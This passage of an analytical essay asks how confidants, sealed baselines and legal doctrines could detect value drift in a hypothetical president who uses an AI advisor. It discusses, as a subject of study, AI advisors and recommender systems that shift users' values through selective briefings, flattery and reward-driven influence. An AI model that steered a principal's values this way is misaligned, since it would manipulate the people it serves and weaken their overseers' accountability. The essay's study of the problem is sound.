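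In Vazire's study, friends judged participants' anxiety and self-esteem less accurately than participants did themselves. Friends were better at judging intelligence and creativity, and both groups were about equally good at judging talkativeness and assertiveness. Vazire's explanation is that friends can't see feelings directly, while people have too much at stake to judge their own intelligence fairly. *Believing in one's abilities* summarizes later studies of abilities, which found that others often judged a person's verbal intelligence better than the person did, but that people mostly knew more about their own social and emotional abilities.

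Values resemble both kinds of trait. Vazire writes in *Bright Spots and Blind Spots in Self-Knowledge* (National Humanities Center, 2010), an essay on her research, that people typically know their own preferences better than anyone else does, which favours asking Dolan. But a president would not want to believe that she cares less about dead villagers than she used to, and that is a reason to ask her friends instead. Vazire's experiment did not test values, so it doesn't show which consideration matters more.

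Friends and relatives also flatter. They rated Vazire's participants more favourably than the participants rated themselves, yet they were better than the participants at telling who was more intelligent and creative. If a confidant rated Dolan's compassion 6 out of 6 two years ago and rates it 4 now, the drop means more than a single high rating, which means little by itself. Parents may be too biased even for this. Vazire said in the Association for Psychological Science's *Who knows you best?* that her team had mostly stopped collecting parents' ratings because they were "useless".

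In Vazire and Mehl's *Knowing Me, Knowing You* (2008), friends and relatives estimated students' everyday behaviour about as accurately, on average, as the students did themselves. The 79 students estimated how often they did 20 ordinary things compared with the average person, then spent four days wearing a small recorder that switched on at intervals. Their friends and relatives made the same estimates about them. Both sets of estimates had an average correlation of 0.26 with the recordings. The students were better at estimating how much they argued (0.28, against −0.05 for friends and relatives), and friends and relatives were better at estimating how often the students went to class (0.33, against 0.07 for the students).

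All these correlations are low, partly because a few days of intermittent recordings are a small sample of anyone's life. A single friend's estimates had an average correlation of 0.23, and pooling several people's estimates barely improved on that. Friends may share blind spots, so five confidants could be much less informative than five independent measurements.

### How visible a person's values are

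Values can't be recorded directly, as arguments can, so researchers compare observers' ratings of a person's values with the person's own. In *A comparison of self-other agreement in personal values versus the Big Five*, Dobewall, Aavik and colleagues (2014) found a median correlation of 0.47 for four broad groups of values and 0.51 for five major personality traits, such as extraversion. They conclude that people can judge the values of those they know well "with remarkable accuracy".

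Agreement is weaker for specific values. In *Value structure and priorities* (Skimina and Cieciuch, 2018), 422 Poles, nearly all in pairs of friends, partners or relatives, filled in a version of Schwartz's portrait questionnaire about themselves and each other. Agreement was between 0.44 and 0.56 for the broad groups of values, but averaged only 0.35 for the 19 separate values. The four values most relevant to Dolan's strikes and her press bill were not among the easiest to see.

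| Value | Agreement between self and observer |
|---|---|
| Protection for all people | 0.39 |
| Control over others | 0.34 |
| Tolerance | 0.23 |
| Safety of society | 0.21 |

Each value had only two or three portraits, so the scores are noisy. Correcting for this raises the four figures to between 0.34 and 0.53. Agreement isn't the same as accuracy, though, because a friend may repeat what Dolan says about herself, or may disagree with her and be right.

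Observers also thought people valued power and achievement more than people said they did themselves. The average gap was 0.36 points for control over others, on the six-point scale. If an examiner compared Dolan's baseline rating of herself with her brother's rating of her two years later, she could seem to value power more when nothing had changed. The examiner should compare her brother's rating only with his own earlier one.

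### Whether observers notice change

These studies compare different people at one time, but drift is a change in one person. The evidence on whether others notice such changes is mixed. In *Four types of change and self‐other agreement on change in personality traits*, Nguyen, Syed and DeYoung (2022) followed 259 college students for a year and a half. The students and people who knew them well rated the students' personalities up to four times. The changes students reported in themselves did not correlate with the changes others saw in them. However, Nguyen and colleagues cite a much longer study of 1,630 older adults that found strong agreement over time.

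*Individual Differences in the Effects of Life Events on Personality Trait Change* found a similar mismatch. Most effects of life events appeared either in people's own ratings or in other people's ratings of them, but not in both. Each side may notice real changes that the other misses, or many of the reported changes may be noise. Either way, neither Dolan's denial that she has changed nor her confidants' certainty that she has would be good evidence of who is right.

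An experiment with a chatbot is closer to Dolan's situation. *Changing personality traits with the help of a digital personality change intervention* (Stieger, Flückiger and colleagues, 2021) tested an app with 1,523 adult volunteers. Its chatbot coached people twice a day for three months to change a trait of their choice, such as becoming more conscientious. Those who received the coaching reported larger changes than a comparison group. Friends, relatives and partners also noticed when people had increased a trait, but did not reliably notice decreases. If values work the same way, Dolan's confidants might notice that she had become more enthusiastic about firm action before they noticed that she worried less about civilians. But the participants wanted to change and may have told their friends so, which would have made the change easier to spot.

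Doctors already rely on other people's observations to detect dementia, because patients often don't notice their own decline. They can collect these observations with two questionnaires that don't require a measurement from before the illness. In the IQCODE (Informant Questionnaire on Cognitive Decline in the Elderly), someone close to the patient compares the patient's memory and everyday thinking with ten years earlier, on a scale from much improved to much worse. In the shorter AD8, that person reports whether eight things have changed, including the patient's judgement and interest in hobbies.

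Dolan's examiner could copy this approach by asking about concrete behaviour and comparing it with her behaviour at a fixed past date. But the accuracy of these questionnaires does not carry over to values. Researchers could check the questionnaires against memory tests and clinical examinations, whereas no examination can confirm that a president's values have drifted. A missed appointment is also easier to notice than a lower regard for villagers. And people agree that memory loss is a decline, but one confidant may think Dolan has become callous while another thinks she has matured.

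### Hubris and the people who hold leaders back

Political history offers many claims that a leader's friends saw a change coming. David Owen, a former British foreign secretary who trained as a neurologist, collected some of them to describe *hubris syndrome*, a personality change that comes with holding power and tends to fade when the power goes. Owen (2010), in *Speech by the Rt Hon Lord Owen*, lists 14 signs that he and the psychiatrist Jonathan Davidson proposed, including contempt for advice, a messianic way of talking and treating the nation's interests as identical to one's own. To be considered to have the syndrome, a leader must show at least three signs, including at least one of the five that aren't also signs of a recognized personality disorder.

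Hubris syndrome is not an official diagnosis. In *Consider the hubris syndrome for inclusion in our classification systems*, Selten (2023) argues that it should become one, but concedes that leaders who have it are very unlikely to let anyone examine them. Experts therefore can't interview the same leader and check whether they reach the same diagnosis.

The evidence is largely other people's impressions. Owen said in The Conversation's *Hubris, power and the correct way to topple dictators* that everyone he spoke to who had worked with Margaret Thatcher or Tony Blair described a change of personality after several years in power. But they were looking back, and a colleague who regrets the Iraq War may remember warning signs that he didn't notice at the time. The signs also mostly concern self-importance and recklessness. Dolan could remain modest and courteous while requiring fewer and fewer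 lives saved for each civilian killed, and nobody looking for hubris would notice the change.

Owen calls someone who restrains a leader a *toe-holder*. The term comes from Louis Howe, Franklin Roosevelt's adviser for two decades, who described his job as supplying "the toe-holds". When Roosevelt became president, Howe moved into the White House as his personal secretary, a post with few official duties, and kept speaking bluntly to him, according to the Eleanor Roosevelt Papers Project's *Louis McHenry Howe (1871-1936)*. Owen quotes remarks such as "Goddammit, Franklin, you can't do that".

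Howe went into hospital in August 1935 and died there the following April. In February 1937, Roosevelt announced a plan to add six justices to the Supreme Court, which had been striking down his programmes. The Senate rejected the plan that July by 70 votes to 20, although his party held 76 seats. Owen thinks losing Howe probably explains the misjudgement as well as any single cause can.

One death is weak evidence for that conclusion. Owen himself quotes a book by Jeff Shesol arguing that Roosevelt did not act rashly, and that many Americans agreed something had to be done about the court. Howe's influence had also been shrinking for years as Roosevelt sought advice from more people. And Howe might not have objected to the plan's aims, since he had adopted Roosevelt's ambitions long ago. The episode suggests that a frank friend can stop a leader from miscalculating, but it isn't evidence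 that Roosevelt's values had changed or that Howe would have noticed.

Clementine Churchill noticed a change in her husband, Winston, less than two months after he became prime minister. On June 27, 1940, with France defeated and a German invasion apparently imminent, she wrote to him that a devoted friend in his entourage had told her his colleagues might come to dislike him for his "rough, sarcastic, and overbearing manner". In the letter, which the International Churchill Society (2020) reprints in full, she added that she had seen a deterioration herself: "you are not so kind as you used to be."

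The warning reached Churchill indirectly. His private secretaries saw how he behaved every day, but they had agreed to put up with it and did not tell him. His wife, who did tell him, had to hear much of it from the friend. She had known Churchill far longer than the secretaries had, yet the account astonished her, because she was used to people who worked for him loving him. The staff may have kept quiet because, as she wrote in her letter, he could sack anyone except the king, the archbishop of Canterbury and the speaker of the House of Commons.

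The letter is weaker evidence on what caused the change and whether the warning worked. The friend guessed, reasonably, that the cause was strain. Owen says the letter restrained Churchill, but no reply survives, and the couple's daughter Mary could only speculate that he took it to heart. His wife was also describing his manner and did not suggest that he had begun to want different things.

Being close to a leader doesn't make someone a restraint. Owen believes that Dick Cheney, George W. Bush's vice president, made Bush's hubris worse.

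### Choosing and questioning confidants

Dolan could choose five confidants before she first uses the advisor, perhaps her brother, a former law partner, a retired colleague from parliament, an old friend who votes for another party and the aide who ran her first campaign. They should know her from different parts of her life, because a change that shows in cabinet may not show at home. Most should not work for her, and at least one should see her only a few times a year.

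At the start, each confidant writes a description of what the leader cares about and predicts her answers to the cards in her baseline. An examiner from outside her office seals the descriptions and predictions. If her brother's predictions, for example, are no more accurate than guessing what most people would say, the examiner should give little weight to his later predictions.

The examiner then interviews each confidant every six months and asks the same questions.

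| Question | Reason for asking |
|---|---|
| How many deaths would she accept on this card now, and how many before she took office? | It turns an impression into a number |
| What has she done recently that would have surprised you before she took office? | An event can be checked with other people |
| When did you last tell her she was wrong, and what did she do? | It tests whether she still hears criticism |
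| Whom has she stopped listening to? | People who object may be disappearing |
| Which AI systems do you use, and for what? | The confidant may be changing too |

The third question is about a particular incident because general ratings of open-mindedness are unreliable. In *Development and validation of a multi-dimensional measure of intellectual humility*, observers who had known someone for an average of 14 years agreed only weakly with that person's own ratings of open-mindedness (0.34) and willingness to be corrected (0.29).

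The confidants should answer separately, before they discuss Dolan with each other or see the advisor's logs. Someone who has just read a year of briefing notes that favour air strikes will look for signs that she has become harsher, and will probably find some. For the same reason, the examiner should ask them what changed and roughly when, not whether the advisor changed her. The examiner can then compare the dates with the logs, the war and the arrival of new staff.

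Confidants also need to keep seeing her. Each should have a regular private meeting, without aides or phones, that her staff can't cancel. None should hold a job or contract that she can take away, and once the group is in place, only a court should be able to remove a member. She can still ignore her confidants under these rules. If she starts skipping meetings with one of them, the examiner should record when that began and what the two last disagreed about.

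Requiring several confidants to agree would prevent many false alarms. Suppose that at each interview, every confidant has a 10 percent chance of reporting a change that hasn't happened and a 60 percent chance of noticing one that has. If the examiner acts only when at least three of the five report the same change, the chance of a false alarm falls to about 0.9 percent, and the chance of detecting a real change rises to about 68 percent. The 10 and 60 percent figures are invented, and the calculation assumes that the confidants make their mistakes independently. The results for the students' friends in the recorder study suggest that the real improvement would be smaller.

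### Flattery, private aims and shared drift

Some confidants will say whatever pleases a president. Keeping their answers from her helps, but they may still expect a leak. The examiner can test for flattery by asking about an unflattering change that is already well documented. For example, recordings of meetings might show that she now interrupts people far more often. If a confidant insists that she is as patient as ever, the examiner should doubt his other reassurances too.

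Confidants may also have aims of their own. The friend from the other party may oppose the air strikes and cite each one as proof that Dolan has changed, while the former aide may hope for an ambassadorship. Choosing people whose interests conflict makes it less likely that three of them will be wrong in the same direction. It also helps to count a change only if the confidant can name an incident that someone else witnessed.

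Honest confidants can get used to a slow change. Suppose Dolan's limit rises steadily from two civilian deaths to ten over two years, and her brother notices only differences of three or more. If he compares her with how she was at the last interview, each rise will be only two, so he will never report a change. If he compares her with how she was before she took office, he will report a change at the second interview, when her limit has reached six. The questions therefore refer to a fixed time in the past. His memory of that time may shift too, so the examiner should compare his answers with the description he sealed at the start. A friend who sees her twice a year has less chance to get used to the change and may notice it first.

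The hardest failure to detect occurs when the confidants change along with her. If her brother asks the same AI system about the war every evening, he may come to see the villagers as she does, and her new limit will seem normal to him. In the example with five confidants, suppose three have drifted with Dolan and each now has a 10 percent chance of reporting a change, whether or not her values have changed. The chance that at least three of the five report a real change falls from 68 percent to 11 percent, so their agreement that she hasn't changed would seem reassuring even though it was no longer informative.

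Confidants should avoid using the leader's AI advisor and should answer the examiner in person, so that no chatbot drafts their replies. Using a different company's product may not protect them, since rival chatbots can shift people's values in similar directions. Including someone who hardly uses AI would be safer, although such people may become harder to find.

Five friends are also not enough to constrain a president. In October 2026, a journalist asked Bryson how anyone could tell whether a president with an AI assistant was still in control or was just endorsing its conclusions. Bryson proposed no test but pointed to the network of other people that should keep a powerful person accountable. Friends can be part of such a network, but they have no power to block an air strike or a press bill. Someone with that power, such as the head of a parliamentary committee, has to learn when at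 least three of the five report the same change. The examiner could tell the committee that this has happened without revealing what the friends said or who said it.

Dolan should hear the details first, but that may not change much. Vazire writes that in her research, small doses of feedback have had little effect on how people see themselves. Selten would rather rely on a worldwide ban on leaders holding power for more than eight years, which doesn't require anyone to notice anything, but Dolan's limit on civilian deaths rose fivefold in only two years.

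## Why drift the leader endorses is hardest to flag

Suppose three of Dolan's five confidants report the same change, and the examiner shows her their reports alongside her sealed baseline. She agrees that she has changed. She says she used to be naive, and that villagers died because she was protecting the people who sheltered their killers. This is *endorsed drift*, meaning value drift that the principal approves of and defends when asked. If this evidence had shocked her, she could have gone back to her old limit. Since she defends the new one, anyone who still objects has to explain why her own opinion of her values shouldn't settle the matter.

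### Judging by the old values or the new

Dolan now thinks a strike expected to kill ten civilians can be justified, so the change in her values looks like progress to her. In her first month, she would have called the same strike wrong and seen the change as corruption. But almost any move away from her old values would look wrong by those values, including one she made after careful thought.

| How she came to accept ten deaths | By her old values | By her new values |
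|---|---|---|
| She weighed full and fair arguments about what a state owes its own villagers | A change for the worse | A change for the better |
| For two years, the daily summaries put civilian deaths in the last line | A change for the worse | A change for the better |

Most people would object far more to the buried deaths than to the fair arguments, yet neither set of values separates the two.

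*Parfit and the Russians* (Beck, 1989) discusses the philosopher Derek Parfit's hypothetical case of a man who tries to settle the question in advance. A young Russian nobleman with socialist ideals will inherit vast estates in several years, and he intends to give the land to the peasants. Because he knows his ideals may fade, he signs a document that will give the land away automatically unless his wife consents to revoke it, and he makes her promise never to consent, even if he begs her. He tells her, "I regard my ideals as essential to me," and asks her to think of her husband as a different and corrupted man if he loses them. In middle age he does lose them, and asks her to revoke the document. She refuses because she made her promise to the young man and only he could release her from it, and Parfit approves of her refusal.

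Dolan's examiner is in much the same position as the wife, holding a file from someone whose ideals have since changed. People may side with the wife only because giving land to peasants seems generous. Suppose instead that a hard-hearted young nobleman makes his wife promise to block any gift to the peasants, and in middle age he comes to pity them. Few people would want her to hold him to his earlier wishes. The two cases differ only in their politics, so the original story gives no general reason to trust the earlier self.

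Beck attacks the case on Parfit's own terms. If the Russian's young and middle-aged selves are distinct, and nobody can bind another person by a promise, then the young man had no right to give away what his later self would inherit. Twenty years will have changed the wife too, so she may no longer be bound either. Beck also argues that if the young husband is as good as dead, she is his widow, and a widow can't give a wife's consent. These absurd results are a good reason not to treat the first-month Dolan as a separate person with claims against the president. Dolan is one person who changed her mind, and the examiner needs some other reason to distrust the change.

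Carers face a similar choice when someone with dementia loses values they used to hold. Franklin-Hall (2024), in *Remaining True to Ourselves*, asks whether carers should consider the person's former values or go by the person's current perspective. A disease explains the change in those cases, but Dolan has no diagnosis, and her memory and arguments may be excellent.

### Eight definitions of serving someone who changes

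Designers of AI systems face the same difficulty when they try to specify what it means to serve a user. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024), a later paper by some of the researchers who simulated recommender systems, gives an example. Alice asks her AI assistant to help her eat healthily and to refuse any future request for unhealthy food. Later, she tells it to forget that and order fast food. If its training rewarded her future satisfaction, the assistant will have learned that soothing her worries about her health works better than encouraging good habits. Alice ends up eating badly and truly satisfied, though her earlier self might be horrified.

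Training usually assumes one fixed set of preferences that scores every step of an interaction, and the system maximizes the total. Carroll and colleagues let the score also depend on the person's state of mind, θ:

total = R(step 1, judged by θ₁) + R(step 2, judged by θ₂) + … + R(step H, judged by θ_H)

The designer then has to choose whose θ does the judging at each step. The researchers compared eight choices.

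| Preferences that judge each step | What goes wrong |
|---|---|
| Those the person has at that moment | It pays to make her easier to satisfy |
| Those she has at the end | Any influence is acceptable if she approves afterwards |
| Those she had at the start | Early preferences get locked in, and she may be miserable later |
| Those she would have had without the system | The system can't help her improve on them, and harmful influence is still possible |
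| Her current ones, but the system may not alter how they develop | The system may be able to do almost nothing |
| Her current ones, looking only one step ahead | Influence that works at once, such as clickbait, still pays |
| One set that the designer considers correct | Somebody has to pick it, and pursuing it can still move her away from it |
| All those she could come to have, each of which must be at least as satisfied as without the system | Often the only thing that qualifies is doing nothing |

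Suppose Bob doesn't want to see conspiracy theories. Showing him one scores −100 by his present preferences, but it turns him into a conspiracy theorist, who scores each further one at +100. Over three steps the total is −100 + 100 + 100 = 100, so a system that maximizes his preferences at each moment will convert him. If his final preferences are used to judge every step, converting him scores positively even over a single step. And if Bob was a conspiracy theorist when training began, a system that maximizes his initial preferences will keep him one, and will convert him back if he changes his mind.

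If we ask Dolan in her third year whether she approves of her new limit, we judge the change by her final preferences, a standard that puts no restriction on how the advisor changed them. (Ordinary users also gave a thumbs-up more often than average to conversations with Claude that researchers had flagged as potentially distorting.) The alternative is to hold her to the sealed file, which means judging the change by her initial preferences.

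The unanimity rule in the last row, which sounds safest, lets the advisor recommend a strike only if every version of Dolan would approve it. The strike that saves 20 more lives than the next best option and kills five civilians was worth −30 to the early Dolan and is worth +10 to the present one, so the advisor may not recommend it. If the strike killed only one civilian, the values would be 10 and 18, and both would approve. In effect, the more reluctant Dolan has a veto. But the rule also counts every Dolan the advisor could bring about, whether or not she ever exists. If the advisor could turn her into a pacifist, it could never recommend a strike.

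Carroll and colleagues assumed perfect knowledge of everyone's preferences, including how those preferences would change, and still found no definition free of serious flaws. They also point out that the same influence can look desirable or sinister depending on the story told about the numbers. Better questionnaires and longer logs therefore can't remove this part of the problem. The researchers are still cautiously optimistic because, even without a theory of how to do it, people manage to help friends whose wishes change.

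### Memory for old opinions

Dolan's defence of her new limit would be more convincing if people could reliably tell what they used to think and what changed their minds. In 1973, the psychologists George Goethals and Richard Reckman reported an experiment that suggests they often can't. They recorded high school students' opinions on 30 social issues, including whether to bus children between schools for racial integration. A week or two later, they put together groups of three students who agreed about busing, plus a fourth who secretly worked for the researchers and argued hard for the other side. Opponents of busing became much more moderate, and most supporters ended up opposed.

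Goethals and Reckman then asked the students to recall their original answers, and reminded them that the researchers had those answers on file. Students who hadn't been through the discussion remembered accurately. The persuaded students remembered answers close to their new opinions, and the former supporters recalled, on average, having opposed busing. None reported that the discussion had changed their position. Some thought it had given them more support for what they already believed.

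Recent events produce similar errors. In a German study described in *Learning from the past*, people answered questions about the pandemic in 2020 and tried to recall their answers at the end of 2022. Vaccinated people overestimated how much they had trusted science and how risky they had thought the virus was, while unvaccinated people underestimated both. The distortion was greatest among people whose vaccination status was important to their identity. A president's stance on a war she is running is probably at least as important to hers.

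Her sealed file can correct this kind of error because it contains her old answers, but it can't show whether the reasons she now gives are the ones that changed her mind.

### Defending an opinion one never held

Research on *choice blindness* shows how easily people give reasons for a view that isn't theirs. In the original 2005 experiment, Petter Johansson, Lars Hall and colleagues asked people which of two faces they found more attractive, then sometimes showed them the other face as if they had chosen it. People often failed to notice the switch and explained why they preferred the face they were shown.

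Hall, Johansson and Strandberg (2012), in *Lifting the Veil of Morality*, did the same with moral opinions. They asked 160 people in a park to rate their agreement with 12 statements. They then used a hidden slip of paper to replace two statements with their opposites before participants read them aloud and explained their ratings. One statement was that Israel's violence in a conflict with Hamas was morally defensible despite the civilian casualties, which is close to the question Dolan faces. Sixty-nine percent of participants accepted at least one reversal, and many argued coherently for the opposite of what they had said minutes earlier. People who described their moral convictions as strong were no better at catching the switch. About 31 percent of the reversals went unnoticed even when the original rating was at the end of the scale.

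The effect can extend to how people intend to vote. During the 2010 Swedish election campaign, Hall, Strandberg and colleagues secretly altered an average of 6.8 of the 12 policy answers given by each of 113 people (*How the Polls Can Be Both Spot On and Dead Wrong*, 2013). When participants explained their answers, they corrected only 22 percent of the altered ones. For 92 percent of participants, the answers then added up to a score for the coalition they hadn't favoured, and all of them accepted it as their own. Participants' voting intentions moved by an average of 15.9 points on a 100-point scale, compared with 1.7 in a control group with unaltered answers. The paper's headline figure, that 48 percent were open to switching sides, is less impressive because it includes the 12 percent who were undecided both before and after.

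The shift in voting intentions did not appear in Argentina, according to *A massive experiment on choice blindness in political decisions* (Rieznik, Moscovich and colleagues, 2017). Participants were also less confident about altered answers than unaltered ones, even when they hadn't noticed the alteration, so part of the original opinion may survive as unease. In the United States, according to *Depolarizing American voters*, false feedback made people see themselves as more open to rival candidates, at least for the moment.

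It matters to a leader whether an opinion adopted this way lasts. In *False Beliefs and Confabulation Can Lead to Lasting Changes in Political Attitudes*, Strandberg, Sivén and colleagues (2018) used a tablet that moved two of each person's answers to the other side of the scale. The 140 participants accepted about half of these alterations and were tested again within minutes and about a week later.

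| Answers on the opposite side from the original | Minutes later | A week later |
|---|---|---|
| Altered, and the participant accepted it | 73% | 41% |
| Altered, and the participant corrected it | 10% | 10% |
| Never altered | 11% | 12% |

Some of this gap is misleading because people mostly accepted alterations to answers they had been unsure about, and such answers probably switch sides more easily anyway. Comparing all altered answers with all unaltered ones avoids that problem and gives an average shift of 12.8 points out of 100 within minutes and 4.6 points after a week.

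Half of the participants only had to confirm their answers, and the other half also had to give reasons. Compared with answers that people had corrected, accepted ones moved about 17 points in the first group and about 26 points in the second. Strandberg and colleagues found the same pattern in a second experiment with 232 people. If Dolan has spent two years defending her strikes in parliament, defending them may have helped convince her.

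None of these experiments involved AI, but an advisor that keeps notes on Dolan could produce a similar effect by accident. If its notes wrongly record that she puts the threat from commanders before civilian deaths, it may open a briefing with "in line with your priorities," and she may accept that description. More generally, her sincerity and good arguments are only weak evidence that she reasoned her way to her view. They aren't evidence that she didn't, either, because someone who has been fairly persuaded will also be sincere and have good arguments.

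### Who may overrule an elected president

Even if the examiner had strong grounds for doubting Dolan's reasons, the decision would still be hers, because voters gave it to her. An unelected official who could set aside her sincere view because it had changed would have a veto over government policy. Her opponents would call for that veto only against changes they disliked. If two years with an AI advisor had made her more willing to negotiate with the insurgents, her generals would be the ones demanding an inquiry.

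Doing nothing also has a political downside. If the advisor's leanings produced her new limit, the company that trained it, or the aide who wrote its instructions, already exercises some of the power that voters meant her to have. Parliament can address both concerns more easily by changing the advisor than by overruling the president. It could replace the advisor or require it to put casualties at the top of every note, and Dolan would still decide which strikes to approve. Taking away a tool she wants is a real restriction, but legislatures already regulate how presidents keep records and spend money.

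Voters can also punish her for breaking a campaign promise to protect civilians, whatever made her break it. But they would have to know she had broken it, and she has a good reason to keep her exact limit secret from the insurgents.

### The case for letting her change

Holding people to their past values can do harm, as a model by three Google DeepMind researchers illustrates. Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero (2026), in *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms*, simulate 1,000 people, each with a personal AI assistant. The assistant learns its user's values from the past and pulls the user back toward them, while conditions in society keep changing. For a single user and steady change, they derive how far the user's values lag behind those that would suit current conditions best:

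lag = v × (α + λ) / (λ × w)

Here v is how fast conditions change, α is the strength of the assistant's pull, λ is how quickly the assistant updates its picture of the user, and w is how quickly the user learns from experience. With the paper's default settings (v = 0.002, α = λ = 0.1 and w = 0.05), the lag is 0.08. Without the assistant's pull, it would be 0.04. In the model, welfare falls as the lag grows, and people whose assistant pulls strongly take longer to recover from a sudden shock. A sealed baseline is an extreme case because it never updates. If something kept pulling Dolan toward it, her lag would keep growing for as long as conditions kept changing.

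The conclusion depends heavily on the model's definition of welfare as how well someone's values fit their surroundings. If two years of war make Dolan's country more brutal, becoming more brutal herself would count as a successful adjustment. Tomašev and colleagues write that they make no ethical prescriptions and that resisting society can be a moral necessity. The model is a good argument against treating a baseline as a permanent standard, but it can't show whether Dolan's new limit is an improvement.

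A more ambitious argument is that leaders' values tend to improve when circumstances allow. On this view, rulers have mostly been cruel because they were frightened of rivals, short of resources or badly informed. A ruler with completely secure power and an honest, extremely capable AI to consult would have little reason for cruelty and plenty of time to reflect, and most people in that position would become kinder. History can't confirm this or rule it out, because such a future has no precedent. Dolan's situation is different, since she has rivals, an upcoming election and an insurgency to fight, and her advisor may be telling her what she would like to hear. Still, some presidents do become more merciful in office, and a test that flagged every change in values would flag them too.

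### Judging how the change came about

If an examiner can't use either the old values or the new ones to judge the change, they can look at how it happened. Nora Ammann, a researcher who writes about AI and changing values, does this in *Risks from causing illegitimate value change (performative predictors)*. She considers a change of values illegitimate when something significantly impedes the person's ability to determine it for themselves and to correct its course along the way, regardless of whether the new values are good.

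In each of her examples, someone comes to love jazz. Daniel suspects that he is missing something, so he spends weeks listening and going to concerts, and could stop whenever he likes. Elsa joins a cult that worships jazz and uses drugs and psychological pressure to make its members love it. Finley had no real interest in jazz until a recommendation algorithm kept showing videos about it. Daniel's change seems fine, Elsa's doesn't, and Finley's is in between, because nobody forced the videos on Finley but Finley didn't go looking for them either. A leader is most like Finley if she consults an advisor every morning for help with budgets and finds, two years later, that she feels differently about villagers.

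Ammann argues that AI assistants could cause such changes without malice. An assistant has to guess what its user wants, and it will guess better if the user becomes easier to predict. It might narrow someone's tastes until they always ask for a burger and fries. Dolan would similarly be easier for her advisor to serve if she always wanted the military option first. One commenter on Ammann's essay disputes part of this, arguing that a system might also gain from making people less predictable. The same commenter adds that even a company with the best intentions would have the problem, because nobody knows how to specify which changes are legitimate.

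The account is provisional, as Ammann acknowledges, and it can be too strict. It would rule out a button that made everyone in the world peaceful, unless people could still change course. It also doesn't specify how much impediment is too much, and human advisers also flatter leaders and select what they show them. But the account is practical for an examiner because it depends on events. Dolan's logs and staff can help establish whether she could have seen the casualty figures, heard the other side and backed out.

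### Telling her and asking again

The simplest remedy is to show Dolan what the auditors found and let her reconsider. Suppose the examiner tells her that, according to the log, her morning notes left out far more about harm to civilians than about threats. If she is horrified and restores her old limit, nobody has overruled her.

Disclosure alone may well have no effect, as it had none on the people who learned after the experiment that their autocomplete tool was biased. Dolan will probably reply that she knew her briefings were selective and would have reached the same conclusion anyway. Strandberg and colleagues' results also suggest that she shouldn't be asked to justify her present limit at this meeting, because giving reasons seems to make an adopted opinion last.

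It would be better to give her what she missed. For a month, each morning note could open with the deaths that the old notes left until the end. She could also read her own first-month reasons and try to write the best case for them before answering the cards again. If her limit then falls, the omissions were probably helping to keep it high, though a month of vivid reports about dead villagers could also have biased her. If it doesn't fall, her answers won't show whether she considered everything and disagreed with her former self or whether two years of habit outweighed a month of better notes.

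### Could the advisor have produced the opposite view?

Another test is whether the advisor could have led Dolan to the opposite view just as easily. In experiments, chatbots have pushed people's moral judgments in either direction. If Dolan's advisor can do the same, her agreement is weak evidence that its arguments were good.

Nobody should run this test on a sitting president, but volunteers can stand in for her. Suppose 100 former officials whose limits are close to her original one discuss a series of strikes with the advisor as she used it, and 60 raise their limits. Another 100 use a version instructed to favour restraint, and 55 lower theirs. The officials' final limits would then depend mostly on which version they happened to get. If the restrained version had persuaded only 10 to lower their limits, part of the appeal of a higher limit would come from something other than the advisor's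 skill.

That something may be fear rather than truth. If fear is easier to arouse than pity for strangers, a bad argument for more strikes would beat a good argument for fewer. A sound argument can also fail the test, because a sufficiently persuasive advisor could talk people out of almost any opinion, including those they hold for excellent reasons. The volunteers also have not spent two years governing a country at war. The test measures how much power the advisor has over people like Dolan. That power is a reason to be careful in using the advisor, but the test can't determine what happened in her case.

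### A break and a second look

Dolan could also stop using the advisor for a while and then decide whether she still agrees with her new limit. The choice blindness results offer some encouragement because, without anyone correcting them, participants returned to their original side on many of the answers they had wrongly accepted. The share still reversed fell from 73 to 41 percent in a week.

Those participants had argued for their altered opinions for a few minutes at most. Dolan has acted on hers for two years, and people have died as a result. To go back to her old limit, she would have to accept that she approved many strikes she should have refused, which gives her a strong motive to keep believing in the new one with or without the advisor. Breaks are therefore more useful early, perhaps every three months from the start, before she has much to defend.

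A change that disappears during the break may still be legitimate, because people forget good arguments as well as bad ones. If the advisor had persuaded Dolan to care more about prisoners, and her concern faded within a month of hearing only from her generals, few people would conclude that indifference was her real view.

### Agreeing to a rule beforehand

In the *Odyssey*, Ulysses wants to hear the Sirens, whose song lures sailors to their deaths. He has his crew tie him to the mast and orders them to ignore him if he begs for release. A *Ulysses contract* is a rule someone agrees to in advance to restrain their later self. Some psychiatric patients sign one, asking doctors to treat them during a future episode even if they refuse at the time. The Russian nobleman's document is also a Ulysses contract.

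Dolan could sign one before she first uses the advisor. A contract that permanently fixed her requirement at ten lives saved per civilian killed would have all the faults of judging by old values, so hers should govern how she changes her mind and leave the result to her. For example, if the number of lives she requires per civilian killed drops by more than half on the cards, she might have to:

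- wait 14 days before approving any strike that her old requirement would have ruled out
- hear the case against the change from two people who don't use the advisor
- explain her reasons to a parliamentary committee in closed session

After that, she can do as she likes. The cards hold the facts constant, so learning that the commanders are more dangerous than she thought wouldn't trigger the rule. Beck's objection also has less force, since the early Dolan imposes only two weeks and some uncomfortable meetings on the later one.

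Unlike Ulysses, who would recover once his ship had passed the song, Dolan may never lose her new values. A psychiatric episode usually ends too, and the patient can then say whether the treatment was welcome, but Dolan may never come to thank anyone for restraining her. Ulysses' crew also knew that the song was deadly, and doctors can examine a patient for signs of an episode. The cards can detect only that Dolan has changed, and that measurement is subject to error.

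The contract also has practical gaps. A president usually can't sign away her constitutional powers, so she could probably revoke the contract on the day it first mattered, unless parliament had made it law. An attack may not leave time to wait 14 days. The people who have to enforce the rule may have drifted along with her. And if she was already consulting chatbots when she signed, the rule may protect values they had helped to shape.

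### Borrowing from the law of undue influence

Courts have long dealt with people who sincerely approve of a decision that someone else may have led them to make. Under the English law of *undue influence*, a person can undo a gift or contract if another party improperly influenced them into making it. Direct proof is rare because such influence happens in private. A court can therefore presume undue influence if the person placed trust and confidence in the other party and the transaction calls for an explanation. The other party then has to show that the person acted freely, often by proving that the person had independent advice. Many American courts apply a similar rule to wills, where a confidential relationship and suspicious circumstances can shift the burden of proof.

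The English case of *Allcard v Skinner* (1887) closely resembles endorsed drift. A woman joined a religious sisterhood, took a vow of poverty and, out of sincere devotion, willingly gave nearly all her property to its superior. But the sisterhood's rules forbade her to seek outside advice without the superior's permission. The judges held that this restriction and the superior's authority over her were enough to raise the presumption of undue influence. They didn't need to find that her faith was false or that the superior had been dishonest.

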